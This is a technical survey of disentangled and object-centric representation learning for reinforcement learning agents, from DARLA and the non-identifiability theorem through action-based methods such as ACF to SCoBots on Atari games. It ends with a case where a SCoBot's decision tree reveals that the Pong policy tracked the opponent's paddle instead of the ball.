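Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, used a β-VAE to process the visual input of a reinforcement learning agent. They wanted a policy that would still work when the agent's surroundings looked different. They first trained the β-VAE on frames without any rewards, then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output, using one of several standard algorithms. Finally, they moved the agent to a changed environment and measured its reward without further training.

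In one task, set in a three-dimensional room, cans and balloons earned a point and hats and cakes lost one. During policy training, cans and hats appeared only in a green room, but in the test they appeared in a pink one. An agent with a separate component for the object can ignore the room, whereas a can in a pink room is new to an agent whose components mix object and room. The β-VAE was trained on images of every object in both rooms.

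The objects vanished from the reconstructions when $\beta$ was high enough to separate the variables. The researchers therefore trained another network to fill in masked parts of frames, passed the original and the reconstruction through it, and compared the resulting features instead of the pixels.

In the other task, a simulated robot arm reached for an object. Some tests used new camera positions and object colours, and others used a real arm.

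Higgins, Pal and colleagues report the median gain over ordinary agents in the changed environments as 270% in one place and 2.7 times in another, which are not equivalent. DARLA also did better than a version with a low-$\beta$, entangled encoder trained on the same frames. In the room task, a disentanglement score correlated with reward after transfer ($r = 0.6$). In the original room, DARLA earned roughly 20% less reward than agents that could adjust their encoders. Letting DARLA adjust its encoder during policy training hurt transfer with the A3C algorithm but not with DQN, and the researchers don't explain why.

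These comparisons don't isolate the effect of disentanglement, because changing $\beta$ also changes how much information the encoder keeps. For the arm, DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 components, while the entangled encoder used all 32. Discarding visual detail might help an agent transfer whether or not the remaining information is disentangled. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) find it unclear whether disentanglement was responsible for the success of DARLA and other applications.

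The evidence that a person could read DARLA's components is weaker than the evidence for transfer. In traversals, changing a single component could change the room's colours, the object or the arm. The numerical score covered only room and object type, and it came from a linear classifier that could use all components at once, so an encoder that mixed the components by rotation could score as well as a readable one. In the DQN version, the policy also passed 64 numbers for each of four frames through two layers of 512 units, so nobody could follow its decisions by reading the inputs, even if each one were correctly named.

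### Why images alone cannot identify the variables

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find the true variables from images alone without further assumptions. The simplest case is a vector $z$ of independent standard normal variables. Let $G$ be the process that draws the image $G(z)$. The probability density of $z$ depends only on its length:

$$p(z) \propto e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2 / 2}.$$

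A rotation $R$ leaves lengths unchanged, so $\hat z = Rz$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. Now define another drawing process that first undoes the rotation, $\hat G(\hat z) = G(R^{-1}\hat z)$. Then

$$\hat G(Rz) = G(R^{-1}Rz) = G(z).$$

The true variables are $x$ and $y$ in one account of the images and $u$ and $v$ in the other, but each image is the same and appears equally often in both. An objective that depends only on images therefore has the same value in both cases, so training finds the same encoder whichever account is true. That encoder can't be disentangled with respect to both pairs of variables.

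One might hope that this is a peculiarity of the normal distribution, since rotating a square of uniformly distributed points visibly tilts it. But the theorem covers any two or more independent variables with a density. For these there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. The proof constructs them:

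$$f(z) = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big).$$

Here $F$ replaces each variable with its cumulative probability, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns these values into standard normal ones. $A$ is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries, and the outer functions reverse the first two steps.

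Suppose the ball's height and horizontal position are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the ball is at height 0.84 and horizontal position 0.50. The corresponding normal values are 1 and 0. These make $u$ and $v$ both 0.71, which becomes (0.76, 0.76) on the uniform scale. If the ball moves sideways to 0.84 at the same height, the new pair is (0.92, 0.50). The transformed variables are also independent and uniform, but a purely horizontal movement has changed both.

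The theorem assumes independent variables, but when a good player plays Pong, the paddle's position depends on the ball's. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables.

### Twelve thousand models

The same researchers then measured how well existing methods worked in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants, seven sets of images, and six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A random seed fixes the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, so changing it should ideally not affect the results.

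The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, enough that a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the runs with good disentanglement. Choosing a setting on labelled images and using it on a different set of images helped only slightly. The chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model in 59% of trials, where chance would give about half. Higgins, Pal and colleagues chose DARLA's $\beta$ by inspecting traversals, so their method already relied on a person's judgement of what looked readable. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that models with higher disentanglement scores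 let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

### Which assumptions could help

The theorem rules out learning the true variables without assumptions, but Locatello and colleagues stress that it leaves room for learning them with the right ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for any structure that real data may have, and that this structure might lead a model to the true variables.

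The β-VAE contains an assumption of this kind. Because it adds noise to each component separately, it favours components that need different precision. This produces readable variables only if the images vary most distinctly along those variables. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much the method depends on this. They trained a β-VAE repeatedly and chose one disentangled and one entangled result. They then trained another network to alter the images slightly, without changing the true variables, so that the images became easier to reconstruct from the entangled representation and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. The table gives the mutual information gap on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, averaged over ten seeds.

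| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation Contrastive Learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The drop from 0.60 to 0.09 suggests that much of the β-VAE's success came from test images that happened to suit it. Zietlow and colleagues say it is an open question whether natural images suit it equally well.

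The other two methods in the table add assumptions about time. SlowVAE assumes that only a few variables change much from one frame to the next. In theory this is enough to identify the variables, but the alterations still lowered its score, so in practice it had relied on the same convenience as the β-VAE. Permutation Contrastive Learning, which is not a VAE, assumes that each variable's present value depends on its past, and the alterations did not lower its score. Other methods use an extra label for each image, such as its time index, or use groups of images known to share the value of a variable. An agent also knows its own actions, which Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use to separate the variables it can control.

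### Control from pixels in 2025 and 2026

Recent results give little reason to expect disentangling alone to improve an agent's play. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) introduces DLPWM, a world model that learns from unlabelled pixels to describe each object in separate parts, such as its position and its other features. Policies trained on these descriptions did worse than those of DreamerV3, a leading world model that represents the whole scene at once.

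*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports better control with a coarser separation. The method splits the representation into a block $\mu$ for task-relevant information and a block $\epsilon$ for appearance, and gives the policy only $\mu$. Training distorts each frame, such as by overlaying another picture, and requires $\mu$ to stay the same. A decoder must also rebuild the original frame's full representation from the distorted frame's $\mu$ and the original's $\epsilon$, which penalises any trace of the distortion in $\mu$. Finally, $\mu$ and the agent's action must together predict the next $\mu$. This is meant to exclude details such as the agent's shadow, which survives the distortions but is irrelevant to control. The method achieved the best results to date in unfamiliar visual conditions on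 simulated control and robot manipulation tasks.

A person still couldn't read $\mu$ entry by entry. The training objectives compare vectors by squared distance, which doesn't change when the vectors are rotated, and the networks that take $\mu$ as input can learn to undo the rotation. The individual components within the block are therefore as arbitrary as $u$ and $v$.

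## Can actions and time separate the variables?

The proof that images alone cannot identify the true variables treats the images as an unordered set. An agent also has the order of the frames, the actions it took between them and the rewards it received. If pressing "up" in Pong moves one thing on the screen without affecting anything else, that thing is probably a separate variable.

### Physics as a training objective

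Jonschkowski (2018), in *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, describes an early method of this kind, developed with Oliver Brock. It turns assumptions about the physical world, called robotic priors, into training losses. From a robot's camera images, actions and rewards, the method learns the representation $z_t$ that best fits these priors. In the formulas below, $\Delta z_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is the change over one step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over recorded steps or pairs of steps.

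Temporal coherence assumes that relevant things change gradually, because objects have inertia:

$$L_{\text{temp}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Delta z_t \rVert^2\big].$$

Proportionality assumes that an action always causes the same amount of change, just as the same force gives the same mass the same acceleration:

$$L_{\text{prop}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \Delta z_{t_2} \rVert - \lVert \Delta z_{t_1} \rVert)^2 \;\big|\; a_{t_1} = a_{t_2}\big].$$

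Causality assumes that if the same action led to different rewards on two occasions, something relevant was different:

$$L_{\text{caus}} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lVert z_{t_2} - z_{t_1} \rVert^2} \;\big|\; a_{t_1} = a_{t_2},\ r_{t_1+1} \neq r_{t_2+1}\big].$$

The exponential is 1 when the two representations coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart, so this loss drives them apart. Repeatability assumes that an action has the same effect, in both size and direction, whenever the situation is similar:

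$$L_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lVert z_{t_2} - z_{t_1} \rVert^2} \lVert \Delta z_{t_2} - \Delta z_{t_1} \rVert^2 \;\big|\; a_{t_1} = a_{t_2}\big].$$

All of these assumptions have exceptions. A robot that drives into a wall stays where it is, which violates proportionality. Two places that look alike to the camera violate causality, and actions with random outcomes violate repeatability. The method can tolerate these exceptions because it only minimises a weighted sum of the losses. The losses also have to be used together, because an encoder that gave every image the same representation would bring all of them to zero except the causality loss.

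In one test, a simulated robot took 5,000 random steps in a square room, with a reward in one corner and a penalty for touching the walls. The method reduced each 768-number image to two numbers that gave the robot's position on a square map of the room. It learned equivalent maps from the robot's own camera and from an overhead camera. In a harder version, the robot could also turn, and seven irrelevant shapes moved around the room. An agent that learned from a five-number representation earned about 430 points per episode, while one that learned from raw pixels mostly spun in place or stood still.

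The two numbers were not the robot's distances from the walls, however. Jonschkowski notes that the axes "can be rotated or flipped". All four losses depend only on distances in the learned space, which rotating or flipping the axes does not change. (An additional penalty on the encoder's weights does depend on rotation, but it is unrelated to the direction of the walls.) With these priors, the encoder therefore learned the right plane, but its axes were as arbitrary as $u$ and $v$.

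A slot car race showed two more obstacles to reading such a representation. The car's position on the track is a single variable, but it took up two components, because one number would have put the start and end of a lap far apart. When the representation had five components instead of two, it also encoded the position of a second car, which the robot could not control and which did not affect the reward. That position sometimes happened to differ between a crash and a safe turn, so encoding it helped reduce the causality loss.

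### One policy for each component

In *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), Valentin Thomas and colleagues tie each component to something the agent can do. They train an encoder with $K$ components $f_1, \dots, f_K$ together with $K$ policies. Policy $k$ earns a reward for changing component $k$ and no other. The reward is called selectivity:

$$\text{sel}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\Delta f_k|}{\sum_i |\Delta f_i|}\right],$$

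where $\Delta f_i$ is the change in component $i$ over one step, and the average is over the action's possible outcomes. Selectivity equals 1 when component $k$ accounts for the whole change. Suppose an action moves a square one step to the right. If the encoder outputs $x$ and $y$, only $x$ changes, and its selectivity is 1. If the encoder outputs $u$ and $v$, both change by 0.71, and the selectivity of each is 0.5. So selectivity, unlike the robotic priors, favours particular axes. The full objective also includes the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, so that the representation keeps the main contents of the image.

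When the agent moved a small square around a grid, two components tracked the square's horizontal position and two tracked its vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the images but did not separate the positions. In another test, the agent could move two handwritten digits independently. The method recovered all four coordinates, almost linearly, even when trained without the reconstruction error.

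Pong is harder because the ball moves regardless of what the agent does. Suppose that in one step the agent's paddle moves four rows while the ball moves four columns and two rows. Even in a perfect encoder, the paddle's component has a selectivity of only 4/10. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot account for things that move by themselves or that other agents move.

*Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed list of policies with a network that proposes a change to the representation and a policy trained to produce it. The score is high if the actual change fits the proposal better than it fits other changes the network might have proposed. In a small maze game, the method found four kinds of change, one for each direction, and grouped a duplicate "up" action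 with the original. However, Thomas and colleagues report that training was unstable and that the method often found fewer kinds of change than there were.

### What consecutive observations have in common

Time provides evidence even about things the agent doesn't control. The ball is usually close to where it was a moment ago, and a background colour may stay the same for a whole episode. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called TED. While the agent learns its task, a classifier looks at the representations $z$ and $z'$ of two observations and judges whether one came directly after the other. Its score is

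$$y = c + \sum_i \Big( |k_i z_i + k'_i z'_i + b_i| - (\bar k_i z_i + \bar b_i)^2 \Big),$$

where every letter except $z$ stands for a learned weight. Each term of the sum compares a component only with itself at the other moment. This form comes from Permutation Contrastive Learning, and it gives the encoder a reason to put each variable in its own component.

The classifier trains on two kinds of false pair. In the first, the observations come from different episodes, and the classifier can tell them apart by a colour that is fixed for each episode. In the second, they come from different moments of the same episode, so the colour doesn't help and the encoder has to represent the things that move. Using both kinds worked better than using either alone.

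In tests on simulated robots, the researchers changed the colours after training. Agents with TED kept more of their reward or recovered it faster than the same agents without TED. TED also raised the disentanglement score, for example from 0.88 to 0.99 on a task in which the agent swings up a pole on a cart. With a different base algorithm, TED raised the score on that task only from 0.53 to 0.64, and a method with no disentangling objective reached 0.92.

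Even a score of 0.99 doesn't prove that each component tracks one variable. The score comes from the test that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues used for the β-VAE, in which a linear classifier identifies the variable that pairs of observations share. Suppose the encoder rotates $x$ and $y$ by 30 degrees. When $x$ is shared, the two components differ by 0.5 and 0.87 times the change in $y$. When $y$ is shared, they differ by 0.87 and 0.5 times the change in $x$. The classifier can therefore always identify the shared variable, even though both components mix $x$ and $y$.

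TED also assumes that the true variables are independent, whereas a good Pong player keeps the paddle near the ball's height. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace this with a weaker assumption. For any two components $i$ and $j$, they require

$$z^i_t \perp z^j_t \;\big|\; z^i_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},$$

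which means that once component $i$'s previous value and the last action are known, component $j$ adds nothing to a prediction of component $i$. The paddle and the ball meet this condition fairly well. The paddle's previous height and the joystick movement nearly determine its height now, so the ball's height adds little, however strongly the two are correlated.

To enforce the condition, the method makes false representations by keeping component $i$ and taking all the other components from another moment with a similar previous value and action. One network learns to distinguish the true representations from the false ones, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. A strict guarantee would need the whole history instead of the last step, but longer histories slowed learning in the experiments.

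In the tests, the agent controlled one of two objects with different shapes, one blue 95% of the time and the other green 95% of the time. When the researchers changed this correlation between shape and color, agents with the new method received 77% more reward on average than the same agents without it. There is little evidence that the components of the learned representation are readable. Dunion and colleagues give no disentanglement scores, because existing scores assume that the variables are independent. They show heat maps in which one component appears to respond mainly to the pole's length, but a heat map can't show whether the component measures the pole's length or its angle.

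### Comparing an action with doing nothing

In Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare the result of an action with what would have happened without it, which none of the previous methods does. They illustrate the idea with a lamp that has two switches. One turns the lamp on or off, and the other changes its light between warm and cold. The lamp also occasionally flickers on or changes colour by itself.

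Suppose the lamp is off and set to warm. In the next moment, it comes on with probability 0.95 if someone presses the power switch and 0.05 if nobody does. Either way, the colour changes with probability 0.1.

| What happens next | Power switch pressed | Nothing pressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.855 | 0.045 | 19 |
| On, cold | 0.095 | 0.005 | 19 |
| Off, warm | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.053 |
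| Off, cold | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.053 |

The probabilities in each row depend on both power and colour, but the ratio depends only on power, because the colour behaves the same way in both cases and its probability cancels. The same comparison for the colour switch would give a ratio that depends only on colour.

ACF requires a no-op action $a_0$, which lets the agent watch the environment without interfering. It also assumes that each action affects only a few variables and that the rest do what they would have done under $a_0$. If action $a$ affects only variable $j$, then

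$$\frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{T(s' \mid s, a_0)} = \frac{T(s'_j \mid s, a)}{T(s'_j \mid s, a_0)},$$

where $T$ is the probability, or probability density, of what comes next.

The agent sees an image $o$ of the state and does not know the function that produced it. Such a function can stretch the space of states in some places and squeeze it in others, which changes probability densities. The density of the next image is therefore

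$$T(o' \mid o, a) = V(o')\, T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $V(o')$ is the unknown stretching factor at the image $o'$. This factor depends on the image but not on the action that led to it. When one divides the density under $a$ by the density under $a_0$, $V(o')$ appears in both and cancels. The ratio for images thus equals the ratio for states, and the agent can estimate a quantity that depends on a single true variable without knowing how states become images.

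### How ACF learns the ratio

ACF represents the probability of the next representation $z'$ as a product with one factor for each component:

$$T(z' \mid z, a) \propto \exp \sum_i E_i(z'_i, a, z).$$

The functions $E_i$ are called energies. Each is a small network that receives the whole current representation, the action and one component of the next representation. A higher value means a more probable outcome. Up to a constant, the log ratio is then a sum of differences:

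$$\log r_a = \sum_i \big[ E_i(z'_i, a, z) - E_i(z'_i, a_0, z) \big].$$

Training combines four losses. The forward loss trains the model to pick the true next representation from a batch, given the current representation and the action. The inverse loss trains it to predict the action from the representations before and after. Lesort and colleagues explain that an inverse model makes the representation keep enough information to recover the action. Together, these two losses preserve what the agent needs to predict the effects of its actions, but a rotated representation can satisfy both.

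The ratio loss trains one yes-or-no classifier for each action except the no-op. The classifier uses $\log r_a$ to judge whether a transition came from that action. Some actions are more common in the data than others, so it adds the correction

$$\zeta_a = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid z)}{\pi(a_0 \mid z)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data. The policy loss trains a network to estimate $\pi$.

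### When the actions identify the variables

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that ACF identifies the true variables under these conditions:

- **Invertibility.** States and images correspond one to one and smoothly in both directions, and so do images and representations. The set of possible states is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece.
- **Control.** For every variable, at least one action has an effect that differs from what would have happened naturally.
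- **Accuracy.** The energies match the true log probabilities, up to constants.
- **Sparsity.** For each action, the difference $E_i(z'_i, a, z) - E_i(z'_i, a_0, z)$ varies with $z'_i$ for at most one component.

Each component is then a smooth, invertible function of one true variable. The components' order and scales remain unknown. But a smooth, invertible function of a single number either always rises or always falls, so a component for ball height could not have the scrambled order described in the first section.

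The proof uses the chain rule. Take an action that affects only variable $j$, and let $r$ be the one component whose energy difference varies. Then for every variable $i$,

$$\frac{\partial \log r_a}{\partial s'_i} = \frac{\partial z'_r}{\partial s'_i} \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial z'_r}\big[ E_r(z'_r, a, z) - E_r(z'_r, a_0, z) \big].$$

The left side is zero unless $i = j$, because the ratio depends on variable $j$ alone. The bracketed term's derivative isn't zero, so $\partial z'_r / \partial s'_i$ must be zero for every variable except $j$. Component $r$ therefore depends only on variable $j$. Repeating this for the other variables matches each with a component. Because the set of states is connected, the matching can't change from one region to another.

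Without the sparsity condition, a rotated encoder can fit the data perfectly. Suppose an action shifts $x$ by a fixed amount, and $x$ and $y$ both have normally distributed noise of the same size. The log ratio is then a straight-line function of $x'$. Since $x' = (u' + v')/\sqrt 2$, the log ratio is also the sum of a term in $u'$ and a term in $v'$. Only the sparsity condition excludes the rotated encoder, and none of the losses enforces that condition directly. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio classifiers encourage it, because they compete to capture what is distinctive about each action.

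### Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey

The researchers tested ACF on three small grid worlds, using 150,000 transitions and five random seeds for each. The observations were 32-by-32-pixel colour images. ACF separated the variables better than three other methods in all three worlds. The positions in these worlds are separate cells, so the states don't form a connected set and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The researchers also set the number of components by hand for each world, which requires some knowledge of the answer.

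In FourRooms, the agent can turn and move, so "forward" changes its horizontal position when it faces east and its vertical position when it faces north. ACF allows the affected variable to depend on the current state. One competing method, which assumes a single pattern of effects for the whole environment, struggled to converge.

In Taxi, no action moves the passenger without the taxi, which violates the assumption of independent control. ACF still found components that mostly moved the passenger when the researchers varied them.

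DoorKey was the hardest environment. The table shows how removing one loss at a time changed the two scores from the $R^2$ matrix.

| Version of ACF | Diagonal (higher is better) | Off-diagonal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without the policy loss | 0.463 | 0.230 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 | 0.103 |

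No action can move the door, and ACF did not recover its vertical coordinate, but this explains only part of the gap between ACF's diagonal score of 0.565 and a perfect 1. If ACF had missed both of the door's coordinates and recovered the other five of the seven variables perfectly, it would still have scored 0.71. It must therefore also have mixed or lost some of what the agent can control.

The results are also only weak evidence for the ratio loss, which implements the central idea. Removing it lowered the diagonal score by 0.057, less than the standard deviation across seeds of 0.077. The drop may be small because the inverse loss also compares energies between actions, including the no-op, and so may provide much of the same information.

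### Groups instead of single variables

In larger world models, the separation has so far been coarser. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained model that represents each video frame by 4,096 numbers. It leaves the encoder unchanged and adds networks that convert these numbers into four groups of 1,024, according to whether the agent can control the content and whether it matters for the reward. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle should go into the controllable, reward-relevant group, and the ball into the uncontrollable, reward-relevant one.

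Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action as an input, and a reward predictor receives only the two reward-relevant groups. Training optimizes all four groups together to reconstruct the original 4,096 numbers, and the reward-relevant groups to predict the reward. The researchers then retrain the world model to predict the new representation. To act, the agent simulates many sequences of actions and chooses one with a high predicted reward. The table gives average scores on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

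| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

A model with the same amount of extra training but no groups scored 0.167 on the training tasks, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The improvement was largest when the background or an object changed, but scores on all three altered mazes were worse than before. On a version of Pong, CausalDreamer scored 0.007, no better than random play. Jha and colleagues did no significance tests.

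Another test changed only the background in two tasks and measured which groups responded. The groups meant for irrelevant content accounted for 79% and 74% of the change, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of the original representation.

A group is much less readable than a variable, because its label gives the intended role of 1,024 numbers but not what any of them represents. The group may not fit that role either. Every group is computed from the whole frame, so the agent's paddle could appear in an "uncontrollable" group, and the researchers did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. The training also doesn't penalise reward-relevant content in the "irrelevant" groups, and the part of the world model that predicts rewards during planning uses all four groups. A person therefore can't conclude that the agent ignored the background,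 even if the background is entirely in the "irrelevant" groups.

### The controls determine the vocabulary

None of these methods labels its components, so a person still has to work out what each one means. For DoorKey, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues collected real observations that gave a component the same value and looked for what they had in common. Unlike a latent traversal, this shows what the encoder puts into the component.

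Actions may also single out components that a person would not choose. Suppose a joystick could move a square only diagonally. Each action would then change either $u$ or $v$, and a method based on sparse effects would correctly recover $u$ and $v$ instead of $x$ and $y$. Similarly, turning one joint of a robot arm can change the hand's position in all three dimensions, so the joint angles are easier to separate than the hand's coordinates, even though people find the coordinates easier to read.

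Learning from actions also requires varied behaviour. If a Pong player always presses "up" when the ball is above the paddle, the data contain no cases of doing nothing in that situation, so the ratio's denominator can't be estimated. Random play fixes this in Pong, but it may never reach the later stages of a longer game.

Even with ideal data, comparing one action with doing nothing would isolate only one of Pong's six variables, the height of the agent's own paddle. An action can affect the ball only through the paddle, often many steps later, so its immediate effect on the ball is usually zero.

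## Can an agent act on objects and their relations?

A person watching Pong sees a ball and two paddles and can tell where each one is. Designers can build the same division into an object-centric representation, which is a list of objects, each with a type and properties such as position and size. The encoder then doesn't have to learn that height is a variable, because every object has a field for it, but it still has to find the objects.

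### Finding the objects in a frame

The most direct tool is a supervised detector such as YOLO or Mask R-CNN. People draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label them, and a network learns to predict boxes and labels for new images. Its output is easy to read, for example "ball, column 80, row 100", but someone must first choose the object types and label the images.

Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and others introduced in 2020, finds objects without labels. It computes a feature vector for each location in the image and keeps a small set of other vectors, called slots. A learned score $m_{nk}$ measures how well location $n$ matches slot $k$, and each location divides its attention among the slots accordingly:

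$$a_{nk} = \frac{\exp m_{nk}}{\sum_j \exp m_{nj}}.$$

The shares for each location add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. The network then updates each slot with an average of the features, weighted by the slot's shares, and repeats the process a few times. A decoder draws a partial image from each slot and combines these into a reconstruction of the frame, which is compared with the original during training. Ideally, one slot describes the ball and another describes a paddle. But a slot has no separate field for each property, so its entries can mix the ball's height and column just as $u$ and $v$ mix $x$ and $y$. In *SegDAC*, Brown and Berseth (2026) also argue that most object-centric methods are limited because they use a fixed set of slots, depend on reconstructing the image or need extra losses.

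SPACE, another method from 2020, does give position its own fields. It divides the frame into a grid of cells, and for each cell the encoder outputs whether an object is present, where its box lies, and a vector describing its appearance. The decoder draws each object from its appearance vector and places it in its box, while a separate part of the network handles the background. This placement step fixes the axes of the box coordinates, because if the encoder rotated them, the decoder would draw the object in the wrong place.

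SPACE still trains on reconstruction, so missing a ball of a few pixels adds little to its loss. Motion can help it detect such objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) uses a training scheme that adds two losses to SPACE. The scheme estimates the background as the most common value of each pixel over 100 frames. Anything that differs from this background has probably moved, and a motion loss trains SPACE to put its boxes there. A continuity loss makes the appearance vectors of the same object similar in successive frames and those of different objects dissimilar.

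*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) reports that training SPACE on motion and continuity raised its F1 score for detecting objects in Pong from 0.11 to 0.87. The average over seven games rose from 0.31 to 0.77.

### Reading objects from the console's memory

OCAtari is a software package that runs Atari games and lists the objects in every frame. One of its two methods for finding objects searches the image for known colours and applies rules about where each object can appear. In Pong, for instance, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but only the paddle appears between the white borders.

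The other method decodes the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what each byte represents, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had people, random agents and trained agents play while the image method tracked the objects. They looked for correlations between each byte and each object property, and changed individual bytes to see what happened on the screen. Anand and colleagues had already located many variables in memory, but a raw byte often doesn't give a position directly. Some games store an anchor point and an offset, and Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category.

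The memory method is about 50 times faster than the image method and scored 0.94 on the same seven games. It can also follow objects that blink or overlap. Most of the agents described below use it for these reasons. However, an agent that gets its objects from the console's memory doesn't have to find them in the pixels, as a robot would have to because it has no such memory.

### From objects to relations to a decision tree

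Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used OCAtari's lists to build Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that is meant to be the policy's only input. SCoBots have two of them in succession, one for objects and one for relations:

$$\text{frames} \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t.$$

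The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames into a set of objects $\Omega_t$. Each object has a type, a current and a previous position, a height and width, a colour and, in some games, an orientation. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a fixed set of functions to these objects and lists the results in $\Gamma_t$. The functions include the distance between two objects, in total and along each axis, and the speed and velocity of a single object. The action selector $\rho$ then chooses an action.

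The ball from the first section is now at column 80 and row 100, and one step earlier it was at column 76 and row 98. If the agent's paddle is at column 140 and row 120, the relation extractor computes a horizontal distance of 60, a vertical distance of 20 and a total distance of 63.2. The ball's velocity is (4, 2) and its speed is 4.5. A person can check each of these numbers against the screen. The extractor can also pass on an object's own properties, such as its height, in case the policy needs them.

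Relations are especially useful to a decision tree, which chooses by comparing one number at a time with a threshold. If the list includes the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, a single test shows whether the ball is above the paddle. A tree that has only the row of each must test whether the ball is above row 100 and the paddle below it, then repeat this for row 110, row 120 and so on. Saulières describes an earlier method for acting on relations, published by Agnew and Domingos in 2018, that represented Atari frames by distances, velocities, accelerations and contacts.

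Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy by making small changes to its weights, but a decision tree has no weights, so the researchers first trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. They then used an algorithm called VIPER to distil the network into a tree, which means training the tree to imitate the network. The tree plays the game, and the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken. The tree then trains on these examples, with more emphasis on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

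After distillation, the tree plays the game by itself. A person can follow the tests the tree actually used to choose an action. In one state of Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. However, following one path is easier than understanding a whole tree, and the researchers list shallower trees as future work.

People can also edit the lists before training by removing an object, a property, a relation or a redundant action. The researchers call agents with such edits "guided". Editing also keeps the lists short. They can grow long because every function of two objects adds at least one number for each pair, and 20 objects form 190 pairs. In Kangaroo, a game with many objects, guidance cut training time from over 21 hours to 6.

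### Scores on nine games

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained SCoBots and pixel-based agents on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames and three random seeds for each. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
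| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as pixel agents in every game and better in five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. In Boxing, this holds only without guidance. The guided agent scored 21 points lower than the pixel agent, so a person's edits can remove something useful.

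The pixel agents were also weak baselines in some games. On an older version of the environments, with a different training setup, the same algorithm scored 10,433 from pixels in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, 17 times the score in the table. The researchers didn't test SCoBots on that version. The results show that an agent can learn to play from named objects and relations, but they don't establish that it plays better than a well-tuned pixel agent.

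### The Pong shortcut

When the researchers read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot playing Pong, they found that it based its actions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.996 between the ball's height and the paddle's over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle therefore also lines up with the ball. The agent may have preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle doesn't.

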